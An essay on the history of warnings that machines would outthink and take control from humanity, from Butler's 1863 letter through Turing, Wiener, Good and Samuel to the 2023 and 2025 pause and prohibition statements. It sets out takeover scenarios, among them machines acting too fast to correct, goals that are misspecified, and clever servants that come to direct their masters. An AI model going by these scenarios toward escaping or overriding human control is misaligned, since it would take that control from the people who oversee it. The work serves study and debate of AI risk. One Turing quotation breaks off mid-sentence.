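# Early warnings that machines would outthink humanity, and the case for pausing to decide what AI is for

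## What does it mean for humans to lose intellectual supremacy, and what would a pause be for?

Since 1863, some eighty years before electronic computers, writers, mathematicians and engineers have publicly warned that machines would one day think better than people, and that people would then lose their say over the future. Several scientists who helped create modern artificial intelligence signed one such warning in October 2025. Most of the people who gave these warnings also called for action, but their proposals differed widely. One wanted every machine destroyed, and another wanted a presidential commission.

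All of them were worried about losing some part of *intellectual supremacy*, the position of being the most capable intelligence on Earth, which humans have held so far. The English writer Samuel Butler already used the word "supremacy" in *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863), for the rule over the world that he expected machines to inherit. But being the most intelligent is different from being in charge, and much of the later argument depends on this difference.

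### Three claims

The *surpassing claim* is that machines will do intellectual work better than people. The mathematician I. J. Good made a strong version of it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), defining an *ultraintelligent machine* as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good also coined the term *intelligence explosion* for the rapid growth in machine intelligence that would follow once machines design better machines than people can. Later writers say "superintelligence" and sometimes define it less strictly. In Hardin's press release *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, applies the word to AI that can outperform all humans at *most* cognitive tasks.

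The *takeover claim* is that machines, not people, will make the decisions that determine humanity's future. The *purpose claim* is that people will lose their standing, or their sense of having something worth doing, even if machines still do what people tell them.

Any one of these can be true while the other two are false. Chess is an example of surpassing alone. In *How the Enlightenment Ends* (2018), the former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger recounts how the chess program AlphaZero started with only the rules and, after a few hours of playing itself, reached a level that had taken human players 1,500 years. It plays better than any grandmaster but decides nothing except the next move, and people still play chess and care who wins. Kissinger might dispute that last point, since in his account players of the board game Go used to seek more from it than victory, and a program that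 plays only to win has changed what the game is. He may be right about Go, but that would show only that people can lose something when they are outplayed, not that they must.

People can lose control to a machine that is no cleverer than they are. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener imagined a learning machine that controls the launch of nuclear weapons. Its builders would have to train it on war games, because fighting enough real wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity first. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win by those rules while the country is destroyed. It doesn't have to be smarter than the generals, only so fast that by the time an officer understands its move, nobody can reverse it. Until then, people would have had no reason to feel outclassed or useless.

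AI can undermine the purpose of a person's work even when it does what it is told and the result is only decent. In an example adapted from The Strategist's *Artificial intelligence and the future of humanity* (2023), an essay on life without "intelligence supremacy", a columnist asks ChatGPT for 800 words on interest rates, trims the draft and signs it. The columnist's job is to have opinions, but the one in the newspaper is no longer their own.

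In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, quoted at length a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician whose bombs killed three people. The passage distinguishes takeover from loss of purpose on a larger scale. Kaczynski supposed that machines could do everything better than people and considered two futures. In one, machines take over without a revolt. People let them make more and more decisions because the results are better, until the system is too complex for people to run and turning it off "would amount to suicide". In the other, a tiny elite keeps control. If the elite is kind, everybody else gets food, medical care and a wholesome hobby, but life is so empty that people have to be engineered to tolerate it. People can therefore lose their purpose without a machine takeover, and in this future the elite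 takes much of what the majority loses.

People can still predict that one of these things will in practice lead to another. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a 1951 talk for BBC radio, the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that once machines could think, they would soon outstrip people, who should then expect the machines to take control. Good wrote that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The AI researcher Roman Yampolskiy thinks that condition is hopeless. According to The Strategist, he told a conference that "you can't indefinitely control something way smarter than you", because control would require a safety device that never failed, for every model from every company.

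AlphaZero does not refute Yampolskiy. A chess program cannot act outside chess, while the machine Good defined would also be better than people at planning, persuasion and whatever else keeping control depends on. Still, the claim that machines would take over once they surpassed people needs its own evidence. Each new record set by a machine supports the claim that machines will surpass people, but by itself is little evidence of who will be in charge.

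Keeping the claims separate also shows which objections apply to each. Proof that engineers can keep machines obedient would refute the claim about takeover but not the one about loss of purpose. Joy recalls the philosopher John Searle telling the inventor Ray Kurzweil that people would not turn into robots or fuse with them, since robots could not be conscious. That may be a good objection to fusion, but it doesn't affect any of the three claims, because a machine that feels nothing can still outplay a champion, launch a missile or write a column.

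### Four requests

Butler asked for all machines to be destroyed at once. A permanent ban is milder because it forbids building a technology without requiring anyone to destroy existing machines. Joy's *relinquishment* is close to a ban. He meant giving up the pursuit of certain knowledge and technologies because they are too dangerous, and he was thinking of robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology rather than machinery in general.

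A *moratorium* is an agreed halt to a kind of work, for a fixed time or until stated conditions are met. The best-known call for one in AI is the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and said governments should force them to stop if they did not do so quickly.

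Bans and moratoria are easy to confuse, even for people who sign the same text. The institute's statement of October 2025 calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" there is broad scientific consensus that the work will be safe and controllable, and strong public buy-in. One signatory, writing in Asia Times, called this a global ban and contrasted it with the temporary pause of 2023. Another, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said in Hardin's press release that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. His description leaves out public buy-in, which is not a safety measure. The prohibition is a moratorium by the definition above, since stated conditions would end it, but it would work as a ban if nobody could ever meet those conditions.

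Others have asked people to refuse certain uses of AI while letting research continue. Joseph Weizenbaum, in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), granted that artificial intelligence might be possible but argued that computers should never make important decisions, because they would always lack compassion and wisdom. The line between refusing uses and banning research is not sharp here either. Weizenbaum elsewhere wanted to rule out anything with irreversible and not entirely foreseeable side effects. According to the commentator Stephen Downes, Weizenbaum's example was automatic speech recognition, which is more a whole branch of the field than a use of computers.

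*Deliberation about purposes* is public discussion of which ends a technology should serve, rather than how to make it safe. Kissinger wanted this for AI, which he described as a powerful technology "in search of a guiding philosophy". He proposed that the US government consider a presidential commission of eminent thinkers to help develop a national vision, but he did not ask for AI development to stop in the meantime.

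So a halt is neither necessary for deliberation nor enough to guarantee it. Joy put deliberation first, writing that if "we could agree, as a species, what we wanted", we might understand what to relinquish. Someone who asks for a pause in order to deliberate puts the halt first, and needs a reason to stop before knowing whether a permanent stop is right. The usual reason is that a technology is much harder to refuse once it is in use.

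### A pause for safety and a pause for purpose

Suppose that engineers pause work on an AI tutor until they can show that it makes no dangerous mistakes, resists misuse and does what the school tells it. Kissinger asked whether we want children to learn values by talking with "untethered algorithms". If the engineers succeed, the tutor will no longer be untethered and the pause will end, but we will still not have decided whether children should get their values from it.

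A pause for safety and a pause to decide what AI is for need different people and end in different ways. Engineers and auditors would do most of the safety work, and they can in principle tell when they have finished, because the system either meets the agreed standard or fails it. No test can show that a discussion of purposes is finished, so some body would have to decide, and the public would have to accept its right to do so. Kissinger points out that entire academic disciplines grew out of the failure to agree on what words like "ethical" and "reasonable" mean. Six months may be barely enough time to write safety protocols, and it is hard to say what a six-month limit on agreeing about purposes would be based on.

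People who pause to ask what AI is for might decide that they do not want it, even if it works perfectly. Engineers who stop to fix a machine don't consider that possibility, because they assume that people will want it once it works.

The 2023 letter opens with questions about whether we should let machines flood our information channels with propaganda, automate all the jobs, "including the fulfilling ones", and develop minds that might replace us. Its signatories add that unelected technology leaders must not make such decisions. They then propose that AI laboratories and independent experts use a six-month pause to write shared safety protocols, which outsiders would audit. In parallel, developers would help policymakers build up regulators, liability rules and institutions that can cope with economic and political disruption. This is a serious program, but it doesn't assign anyone to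 decide whether the fulfilling jobs should be automated.

The 2025 statement goes further by making public buy-in a separate condition, but the public can consent to a technology without having decided what it should be for. The suggestion in The Strategist's essay to limit development, perhaps temporarily, "while we think through the implications" is a plainer request for a pause to decide what AI is for.

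The question of whether a machine is safe cannot be fully separated from the question of what it is for. Wiener wrote that when people cannot interfere with a machine in time, they had better make certain beforehand that the purpose they give it is the one "which we really desire". Engineers cannot check that without knowing what "we" desire. The more a machine does on its own, the more its safety depends on somebody having settled what that is. The 2023 letter illustrates the difficulty when it asks for AI that is "loyal" without saying to whom. In Kissinger's example of a Go program, people chose the goal, and the program pursued victory because they had set it to. The example therefore does not support his claim that AI "establishes its own objectives", which would take the choice of ends away from people altogether.

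Even so, a machine that faithfully carried out the plans of Kaczynski's elite would pass Wiener's test. The test covers whether a machine does what its owner wants, not whether the owner's wishes should shape everyone else's life.

### Two standing replies

Good argued in 1970 that even if the chance of an ultraintelligent machine arriving soon was small, the repercussions would be so enormous that it was "not too early to entertain the possibility". His remark, reprinted in the historical timeline *AI Risk & Opportunity*, answers the *too-early argument* that policy should wait until the technology is closer and better understood.

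The *inevitability argument* holds that restraint is futile because someone else will build the technology anyway. Some people who gave warnings, including Wiener, have believed it too. He wrote of his own science of control and communication that "we do not even have the choice of suppressing these new technical developments" (in Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*).

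If it is wise to wait, that is as much a reason to delay deliberating about what AI is for as to delay halting its development. The claim that AI is inevitable is mainly an argument against bans and moratoria, since people can debate what a machine is for while others build it, though they may reach their conclusions too late to change much.

### The main warnings by date

- 1863: Butler predicts that machines will rule the world and calls for their destruction.
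- 1951: Turing tells BBC radio listeners to expect machines to take control.
- 1960: Wiener warns in *Science* that machines may act too fast for people to correct them.
- 1965: Good defines the ultraintelligent machine and predicts an intelligence explosion.
- 1972: Weizenbaum, in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, takes issue with the stock essay that praises computers and then adds a caution.
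- 1976: Weizenbaum argues that computers should never make important decisions.
- 2000: Joy calls in *Wired* for the relinquishment of technologies that are too dangerous.
- 2018: Kissinger proposes a presidential commission to help develop a national vision for AI.
- 2023: The Future of Life Institute calls for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems.
- 2025: The same institute publishes a call to prohibit superintelligence until two conditions hold, as Bloomberg reports on October 22.

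## Who first argued that machines would take control from humans?

Samuel Butler is usually credited with making this argument first. He was 27 and farming sheep in the back country of Canterbury, New Zealand, when *The Press* of Christchurch printed his letter "Darwin Among the Machines" on June 13, 1863, under the pseudonym "Cellarius". The letter applied the idea of evolution from Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, published less than four years earlier, to machinery.

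### Butler's letter

Butler compares the lever, which he treats as the ancestor of all machines, with the engines of the *Great Eastern*, the largest ship of the day. Animals and plants had changed far more slowly than machines. He therefore counts machines as a new kingdom of life, which followed animals as animals had followed plants.

Butler thought that usefulness to people determines which machines survive, much as natural selection does for animals and plants, because people keep and improve the designs that serve them. One of his examples is the watch, a small descendant of the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century that might one day drive clocks to extinction.

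Butler based his prediction on how people keep giving machines more "self-regulating, self-acting power", which he expected to be for machines what intellect has been for the human race. In his account, people who go on making improvements that suit them are breeding the creatures that will replace them as the dominant beings, even if nobody wants a successor to humanity.

Butler admits that machines need people, since in 1863 they could not feed, repair or reproduce themselves. He concludes that they will treat us kindly, much as we treat horses and dogs, and that we will probably be better off as their domestic animals than in our "present wild state". Because more men spend their lives tending machines every day, he thinks it is only a matter of time before machines take control.

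After this rather comfortable forecast, Butler calls for "war to the death" against every machine and a return to humanity's primeval condition. He argues that any objection that this is impossible proves his case, because it means people are already slaves and have accepted it.

That last move is a defect because it makes the argument impossible to refute. People who refuse to smash their machines might be enslaved, or they might simply like having them. The part about selection also has a gap, because a breeder who keeps only obedient dogs ends up with obedient dogs, and people who keep only useful machines should likewise end up with useful ones. The best reply on Butler's behalf is that people choose machines one at a time, and nobody chooses how much tending all the machines together will require. This is a believable account of how a society comes to depend on its machines, but it does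 not explain how the machines would come to decide anything. People still draw up the timetable for a railway even when their town would starve without it.

Butler also gives no reason to destroy masters who would make us happier. His objection must be to being ruled at all, however well.

### A country that destroyed its machines

Butler rewrote the letter for a London paper in 1865 and then enlarged it again for *Erewhon*, a satirical novel about a traveler who discovers an unknown country. In the *Preface to the Revised Edition* (1901), he recalls that the first edition sold out in about three weeks.

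The country in Butler's *Erewhon* (1872) had advanced machinery until a professor published a book proving that machines would supplant the human race, and convinced the nation. The Erewhonians destroyed every machine that had been in use for 271 years or less, a figure reached "after a series of compromises", and banned all further inventions and improvements. Illness is a crime in Erewhon, and the law treats inventors as if they had typhus.

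Butler had allowed no exceptions in the letter, but the people of his imaginary country had to bargain. The number 271 is a joke with some sense in it, because anyone who bans only part of a technology has to draw a line, and people with something to lose will haggle over where it goes.

The traveler translates extracts from the professor's treatise, *The Book of the Machines*. Their argument is about consciousness, which the letter had hardly touched. The professor imagines someone looking at the Earth when it was a hot, cooling ball. That observer would have denied that anything conscious could ever come from it, and would have been wrong. The professor suggests that we might be just as wrong to deny that a steam engine could be conscious.

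He then turns to a potato in a dark cellar, which sends its shoots along the floor and up the wall toward the light. Perhaps the potato has a low kind of consciousness, in which case the better machines may have the beginnings of it too. But even if the potato is purely mechanical, conscious machines could descend from the present ones, just as conscious humans, if evolution is true, descended from things that had no consciousness.

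All this shows at most that conscious machines are possible. The professor thinks the matter is urgent because machines are developing so quickly. He supposes that conscious beings have existed for twenty million years, and asks his readers to look at what machines have done in the last thousand. He fears "the extraordinary rapidity with which they are becoming something very different" rather than any existing machine. He wants people to stop this development while they still can, even if that means destroying advanced machines that he admits are harmless. He does not think it will ever be safe to trust a machine's moral sense, though he notes that some people will say human moral influence can keep machines in order.

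This is a better argument for stopping than the one in the letter, because it applies even if no one is enslaved yet. But it depends on the rapid progress continuing, and a thousand years of improvements to mills and engines is weak evidence that machines will acquire minds.

In the *Preface to Second Edition*, dated June 9, 1872, Butler complained that some reviewers had misread these chapters as an attempt to reduce Darwin's theory to an absurdity. He wrote that he had "the most profound admiration" for the theory, but blamed himself for not explaining his intention. He then hinted that the chapters were an example of "the specious misuse of analogy" and that he had a particular book in mind, which no reviewer had guessed. In a letter to Darwin, he identified it as *The Analogy of Religion*, Bishop Joseph Butler's 1736 defense of Christianity.

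If we take Butler at his word, the machine chapters show how analogy can make a bad conclusion look proved. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot (2015), in *Mocking AI Panic*, says instead that he was ridiculing opponents of the machine age, though his preface does not mention them. Neither explanation accounts for how long he stayed with the idea. In *Unconscious Memory* (1880), he recalls asking himself whether life might be just a very intricate mechanism and, if so, why machines should not become complicated enough to count as living. Butler was probably serious about the premise and joking about the war. The argument could still be sound, and later readers took it up without the joke. They included Norbert Wiener and Alan Turing, who had been fond of *Erewhon* since his teens.

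### Britain's "electronic brains"

The idea reached a mass public in Britain in 1946, before the country had a working modern computer. On October 31 Lord Mountbatten, the naval commander and statesman, told the British Institution of Radio Engineers that it now seemed possible to build an "electronic brain" that would do work like that of the semi-automatic part of the human brain. He said that some of the machines then being designed would exercise choice and judgment, and even play a mediocre game of chess. He spoke of a "revolution of the mind". Much of his information came from the National Physical Laboratory, where Turing was designing a computer called the ACE.

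The fear came from newspapers. Oxford University Press' *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence* quotes several from the following years. One predicted a takeover in which "the controlled monster" would become "the monster in control" and reduce people to "degenerate serfs". Others worried about work and the loss of purpose, and expected people to end up as "moronic button-pushers, lever-pullers, and dial-watchers" serving an aristocracy of super-minds.

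Scientists tried to calm the discussion. Douglas Hartree, a mathematician who had worked on earlier calculating machines, wrote to *The Times* that "electronic brain" was a misleading term because a computer can do only what it is instructed to do. Turing's director at the laboratory, Sir Charles Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist, backed him in a second letter, writing that the new machines would not replace thought but "increase the need for it". He had been less careful on the radio a few days earlier, when he told listeners that the British machine would correspond to "a rather higher level of the brain" than the American ones did, according to *Brains, Tortoises, and Octopuses* (Jones, 2016), a history of BBC talks on the subject.

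Geoffrey Jefferson, professor of neurosurgery at Manchester, made the most prominent attack on the idea of thinking machines. In *The mind of mechanical man*, his Lister Oration, given in London on June 9, 1949, he argued that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet or compose a concerto because of thoughts and emotions it had felt. He worried about the effect on people of believing that they were machines themselves, not about machines taking over. He thought this belief would erode religion and serve "certain political dogmas inimical to man's happiness", which his audience, with the Cold War under way, would have taken to mean communism.

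*The Times* asked for a reply from Turing, who by then was also at Manchester, working on the university's computer. He told the paper that he saw no reason why a machine should not enter any field of the human intellect and in time compete on equal terms. He did not exclude sonnets, though he thought a sonnet by a machine would be "better appreciated by another machine".

Dom Illtyd Trethowan, a Benedictine monk, wrote in to urge responsible scientists to dissociate themselves from this program, and cited the Erewhonians' precautions against hostile machines. The *British Medical Journal* concluded that Turing had probably not meant the remark about sonnets "to be taken too seriously".

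The argument continued at a philosophy seminar in Manchester on October 27, 1949. The seminar notes, published as *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, record that Max Newman, the mathematician who had brought Turing to the university, thought logic could not settle whether machines could think. He held that those who denied it were relying on a belief that a machine can do nothing radically new, and that this belief should be tested by experiment.

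### Turing's two talks

Turing's remarks about the future come from two talks he gave for BBC radio in 1951. Writers often conflate the talks, although he made different predictions in each.

The BBC broadcast Turing's talk *Can Digital Computers Think?* on May 15, 1951. Turing mainly argued that if a brain is a kind of machine, then a digital computer with a suitable program will behave like a brain. Hartree had said in the same series that a computer follows its instructions "literally and blindly". Turing agreed that a machine does only what we order it to do, but he said we need not know "what the consequences of these orders are going to be" when we give them. Hartree's point had reassured people because it seemed to leave the programmer in charge, but a programmer who cannot foresee what a program will do has only limited control over it.

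Near the end of the talk, Turing asked where we should be if a machine came to think more intelligently than we do. He said that even if we could keep the machines subservient, for instance by "turning off the power at strategic moments", "we should, as a ...". So in this talk he allowed that people might stay in control but lose their standing.

He then compared the danger with the possibility that the pig or the rat might supersede us. Hardly anyone would dispute that this is possible in theory, he said, but we do not worry about it because we have lived with pigs and rats for a long time without their becoming much cleverer. He thought the danger from machines was "much closer". If it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next millennium, which made it "remote but not astronomically remote", and he said it could certainly give us anxiety.

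Turing gave the other talk, "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", on *The '51 Society*, a program made in Manchester on which a panel discussed each week's talk. He disputed the saying that you cannot make a machine to think for you. He described how a fairly simple machine might learn by keeping "indexes of experiences", which would list the situations it had met, what it had done in each, and whether the result was good or bad. An educator would choose some of the experiences for it, as a teacher does for a child.

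Turing then assumed "for the sake of argument" that such machines were possible and considered the consequences. He expected great opposition, unless religious toleration had advanced since Galileo's time. Intellectuals would also object, for fear of losing their jobs. He thought this fear was probably mistaken, since they would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying.

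Alan Turing argued in a 1951 lecture that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers". He reasoned that they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He therefore expected them to take control at some stage, as Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* had described in 1872.

Turing gives better reasons than Butler did for why machines that learn would overtake people, because a machine that keeps its experience and shares it does not have to start again with each generation. His "therefore" also assumes that cleverer machines would take charge, but he gives no reason of his own for this and refers the listener to a novel. He also does not explain why people could not use the power switch he mentioned in the May talk.

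On January 14, 1952, the BBC broadcast *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?*, a discussion between Turing, Jefferson and Newman, moderated by the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. It is the earliest known recorded discussion of artificial intelligence. It was also Turing's last defense of his project in the media, and he found Jefferson disappointing. That same month the police brought a case against Turing for "gross indecency", the charge then used against homosexual men. He wrote to a friend that he feared people would now reason: "Turing believes machines think. Turing lies with men. Therefore machines do not think."

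### Did Turing mean it as a warning?

Jack Copeland, the philosopher who edited Turing's papers as *The Essential Turing* (2004), dismissed the vision of computers taking control as "hackneyed" and wrote that it was no doubt "comic-strip stuff". That describes how the passages sound to a reader who has seen many robot films. Turing's listeners in 1951 had seen far fewer, and later films' overuse of the idea doesn't make his prediction a joke. Turing had also been saying similar things since 1947, including in a 1948 report for the National Physical Laboratory, which suggests he meant them seriously.

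Proudfoot hears "gentle mockery" of people who panic about machines, though with "a serious edge". She points out that Turing seemed almost to welcome the humbling of the human race. He did mock plenty, as in the line about sonnets. But the remark about the pig and the rat, which she also counts as a dry put-down, supports her reading less than it seems to. In the talk, Turing draws a contrast: we can safely ignore the pig because it is not getting cleverer, whereas the machines may be. Only when quoted alone does the comparison suggest that fearing a clever machine is as silly as fearing a clever pig. The essay published by Oxford University Press agrees with Proudfoot and treats Turing's mention of *Erewhon* as a signal that the pig remark was ironic, but he mentioned *Erewhon* in the other talk.

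Bernardo Gonçalves, who has studied Turing's irony at length, agrees that Turing was writing satire but thinks it was aimed more narrowly at intellectuals who guard their power. Gonçalves's best evidence is a lecture Turing gave to the London Mathematical Society in February 1947. Turing divided the people who would work with the new computer into "masters", who plan its tasks, and "servants", who feed it cards, and predicted that the machine would in time take over from both. The masters might refuse to let this happen, he said, and would then make their work look mysterious and fend off awkward suggestions with "well chosen gibberish". He called this reaction "a very real danger". In the 1948 report he again remarked that intellectual people were unwilling to admit a rival because "they have more to lose".

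This explains why Turing keeps mentioning intellectuals in his forecasts, and why he offers them such unkind comfort in 1951, a lifetime of trying to follow what the machines are saying. It explains less well why he says in the May talk that we should feel humbled "as a species". Gonçalves goes further and suggests that Turing hoped intelligent machines would spread power more evenly through society. That is hard to reconcile with machines taking control, which would leave the servants no better placed than the masters. Denis Williams, a friend from Cambridge, remembered that with Turing "jest and earnestness were often closely intermingled", and the talks support this. Turing's jokes are mostly about how people would react, while his forecast about machines changes little from year to year.

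Turing did not ask anyone to act on his forecast, so it was not a warning in Butler's sense. He proposed no pause, no ban and no public discussion of what thinking machines should be for. In the 1948 report, he listed among the objections to intelligent machinery people's reluctance to accept a rival and the religious feeling that building such a machine would be irreverent. He called both "purely emotional" and said they did not really need refuting. At the end of his 1950 paper, which Jefferson's oration had helped provoke, he hoped that machines would eventually compete with people in all purely intellectual fields, and discussed where to start.

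In the May talk he did ask for restraint on one point. He hoped nobody would put great effort into giving machines a human shape, because the results would have something like "the unpleasant quality of artificial flowers".

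## Why did Norbert Wiener warn about machines that learn, and how was he answered?

Norbert Wiener warned about learning machines because he expected them to pursue the goals people gave them faster than people could notice the goals were wrong. He taught mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and had founded the study of control and communication in machines and living things with his book *Cybernetics* (1948). Unlike Turing, he wanted people to act on his warning. The best-known reply came from Arthur Samuel, an IBM researcher who had written the checkers program that Wiener used as his main example.

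### Early appeals

In 1949 *The New York Times* asked Wiener for an article on the coming machine age. An editor disliked the first draft, received a second, and then asked for the first one back to combine the two. Wiener was in Mexico by then and gave up on the article. An independent scholar found the second draft in the MIT archives in December 2012, and the reporter John Markoff published excerpts in the *Times*.

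Much of the draft is about work. Wiener expected computers, connected to gauges and motors, to run factories with almost no employees, and he thought routine factory workers would become "not worth hiring at any price". If society went on valuing people as factories did, he foresaw "an industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty". The draft also contains the main idea of his later article. He wrote that machines will do what we ask of them "and not what we ought to ask them to do", and that any independence we give a machine that learns brings "possible defiance of our wishes".

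In August 1949 Wiener also wrote to Walter Reuther, president of the United Automobile Workers, to warn him that such factories were coming and to offer his help. He did not have high hopes for the unions. In a passage that Radical Notes reprints, he described their officials as used to disputes about wages but "totally unprepared" for the larger questions on which the existence of labor depended. He did not blame them, since they had gone straight from the demanding life of a worker to the equally demanding one of an administrator.

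Wiener called the moral position of scientists in his field "not very comfortable". He thought they could not suppress the new techniques, so in *Cybernetics* he asked them to make sure that many people understood where the work was going, and to keep their research as far as possible from war and exploitation.

### The argument of 1960

Wiener set out his full argument on December 27, 1959, in a lecture in Chicago to a committee of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The journal *Science* printed it the following May.

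Wiener wrote that the machines of his day "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". He entirely rejected a belief he attributed to the man in the street, that nothing can come out of a machine that has not been put into it. People inferred from this that a machine always remains subject to its maker, who can step in at any moment and change what it does, and many had used this to dismiss Butler's prediction. Wiener replied that the machines of Butler's day had supplied only power, while the new ones did a certain amount of thinking and communicating.

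Wiener also warned that a machine may finish a task long before its makers understand how it did so, even if they can eventually understand every part of it. Their criticism may therefore be sound but come too late to help. He compared them to a driver who reacts only after the car has hit the wall.

Wiener therefore insisted that people decide a machine's purpose before switching it on, and warned against giving it only "a colorful imitation" of what they want.

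Wiener thought the brain would stay ahead of machines at some level of reasoning for a long time, though that level might keep rising. His argument requires only a machine that acts on its own and does things people cannot undo. A fast machine that only advises people, and leaves them to act, is not dangerous in this way.

### Checkers, bottles and a philosopher slave

Wiener's evidence that machines could outdo their designers came from checkers. The simplest game-playing program scores each move by adding up factors such as pieces gained and freedom to move, each with a fixed weight, and picks the move with the highest score. Anyone who finds a weakness in its play can exploit it in every later game. A program that learns also periodically reviews its past games, works out which weights would have best fitted the won games as opposed to the lost and drawn ones, and uses those weights from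 then on.

After 10 to 20 hours of this, Wiener reported, such programs were markedly better at checkers than the people who had written them. They were still clumsy in the endgame, because most of them used the same strategy from the first move to the last. He concluded that the programs had escaped from the "completely effective control" of their makers. The makers still had some control, since they could pull the plug and the programs could do nothing except move pieces, but they could no longer foresee how the programs would play.

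In another example, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum production and goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsalable bottles before learning that he should have stopped six months earlier. Six months is long enough to check a warehouse, so the example illustrates speed less well than it illustrates Wiener's point that an off switch is useless to people who do not know when to press it. He compared them to patients with locomotor ataxia, who have sound muscles but cannot stand up because they do not feel their bodies' position.

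Wiener's most serious case is a machine that fights a nuclear war by the rules of a war game. In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), he added that the programmers would have to include their own side's survival in the definition of victory. He doubted that they would think of everything, because there were no experts in atomic war; nobody had been through one in which both sides used the bomb. He also thought that some people had reasons not to look too closely. If such a war could only destroy both sides, generals would lose their purpose and missile companies would lose an ideal market, since each missile can be used only once.

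Wiener's remaining example is slavery, which he considered self-contradictory as well as cruel. The owner wants a slave who is intelligent enough to be useful but also obedient, and Wiener wrote that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He supposed that many Greek philosophers owned by duller Romans had ended up directing their masters. As machines became more capable, he wrote, the catastrophe Butler had foreseen would come nearer.

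This example does not fit well with the others because the Greek had wishes of his own, while the bottle factory does harm only by carrying out its owner's wish as stated. Wiener was describing two dangers, a servant with its own aims and a servant with none, and his evidence from checkers supports only the second. The comparison still holds in one respect, since a master who depends on a cleverer servant's advice cannot easily check it, whatever the servant wants.

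Wiener ended the article by applying the argument about time to science itself. In this case people are fast and science is slow, since fifty years in the history of science are like a day in a person's life. A scientist who hopes that the work will do good can therefore see only a small part of where it leads. Wiener accepted that incomplete knowledge is better than none, but he rejected the conclusion that "the faster we rush ahead" to use new powers, the better, which is one of the usual arguments against a pause. He did not propose a pause himself, but he asked his colleagues to use their full imagination to examine where those powers might take us.

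### Samuel's refutation

Newspapers reported Wiener's views. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces one headline that reads "Machines That Think Held Evil" and another, from 1960, in which IBM's experts assure readers that electronic brains are no threat.

Samuel replied in *Science* on September 16, 1960. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* gives the central passage. Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie and that "it does not possess a will". He argued that its apparent intentions are the programmer's, or are derived from them by rules the programmer also supplied, and that nothing comes out of it that was not put in, except when it occasionally malfunctions. He thought that anyone who disagreed had to believe either in magic or that people's actions are as mechanical as a machine's.

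Samuel's own program is a good test of this, because he knew exactly what he had put into it. In *Will the computer outwit man?*, the journalist Gilbert Burck (1964) explained to *Fortune* readers that Samuel stored a model of the checkerboard in the computer and had it look ahead at possible moves, replies and counterreplies. A game offers about 10<sup>40</sup> choices, too many for the computer to examine, so Samuel gave it two routines for learning from experience. One stored past positions and how they had turned out, and the other improved how the program judged positions.

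Samuel had supplied all the rules, but the program still beat him. Wiener wrote in *God and Golem, Inc.* that a designer who had foreseen all the habits his machine would acquire "should have no difficulty in defeating his own creation". By his account, the program won rather consistently for a considerable period, until Samuel, who had never been an expert, studied and practiced enough to win again. Burck wrote a year or so later that the program "now consistently beats him", so either it had improved again or one of the two men was misinformed. Wiener's point holds either way, because the program had learned to play better than Samuel, at least for a time.

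Samuel and Wiener were mostly answering different questions. Samuel explained where a machine's aims come from, and he was surely right about a checkers program. Wiener was asking whether the person who supplies the aims can foresee what a machine will do with them. Samuel's phrase about subsidiary intentions even fits the way the war machine would go wrong, since the machine would derive a ruinous plan from its programmers' aim by rules they wrote. That would take no magic, and nothing would come out that the programmers had not in some sense put in. Turing had made much the same reply to Hartree nine years earlier.

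Good (1962) noticed the same weakness in the old saying that a computer does only what people program it to do. He wrote that the saying had been useful for explaining computers to beginners, but had "begun to wear thin" now that computers were playing checkers and proving elementary theorems.

Samuel's reply does weaken the comparison to a slave who comes to dominate his master, since that slave would need a will. Samuel also kept the blame on people, and Wiener agreed. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview published by U.S. News & World Report in February 1964, weeks before he died, Wiener said that if people let machines become smarter than they were, the result would be suicide, not assassination.

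### Does the teacher stay on top?

Samuel also argued that to teach a machine to be intelligent, people need more understanding than the machine will have. He expected programs to change their own rules, and machines even to design more powerful machines. But he told Burck that people would first have to show them how, and would therefore stay on top. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, had already called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man".

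His program is awkward evidence for this too. Samuel understood how it learned, but it still became better at checkers than he was. He answered that it won only through perfect memory, accuracy and speed, which let it do in seconds an unimaginative analysis that would take a person years. That may be a fair description of how it won, but it is also close to what Wiener feared, since a check that takes years is little use to an officer who has seconds to react to a machine's plan.

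Samuel admitted one possible exception, a machine as complex as the brain that acted independently of people. He thought building one was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. Burck added an estimate by others that copying the brain's cells and connections would cost more than $1 quintillion, at five cents a cell and one cent a connection. That total is wrong, because Burck gives the brain 10 billion cells with an average of 100 connections each, which would cost about $10.5 billion, roughly a hundred million times less. Even at 10,000 connections per cell, the highest number he mentions, the total would be about $1 trillion. The cost estimate therefore doesn't support Samuel's view that such a machine was a distant prospect, though he may have been right, since nobody knew how to wire one.

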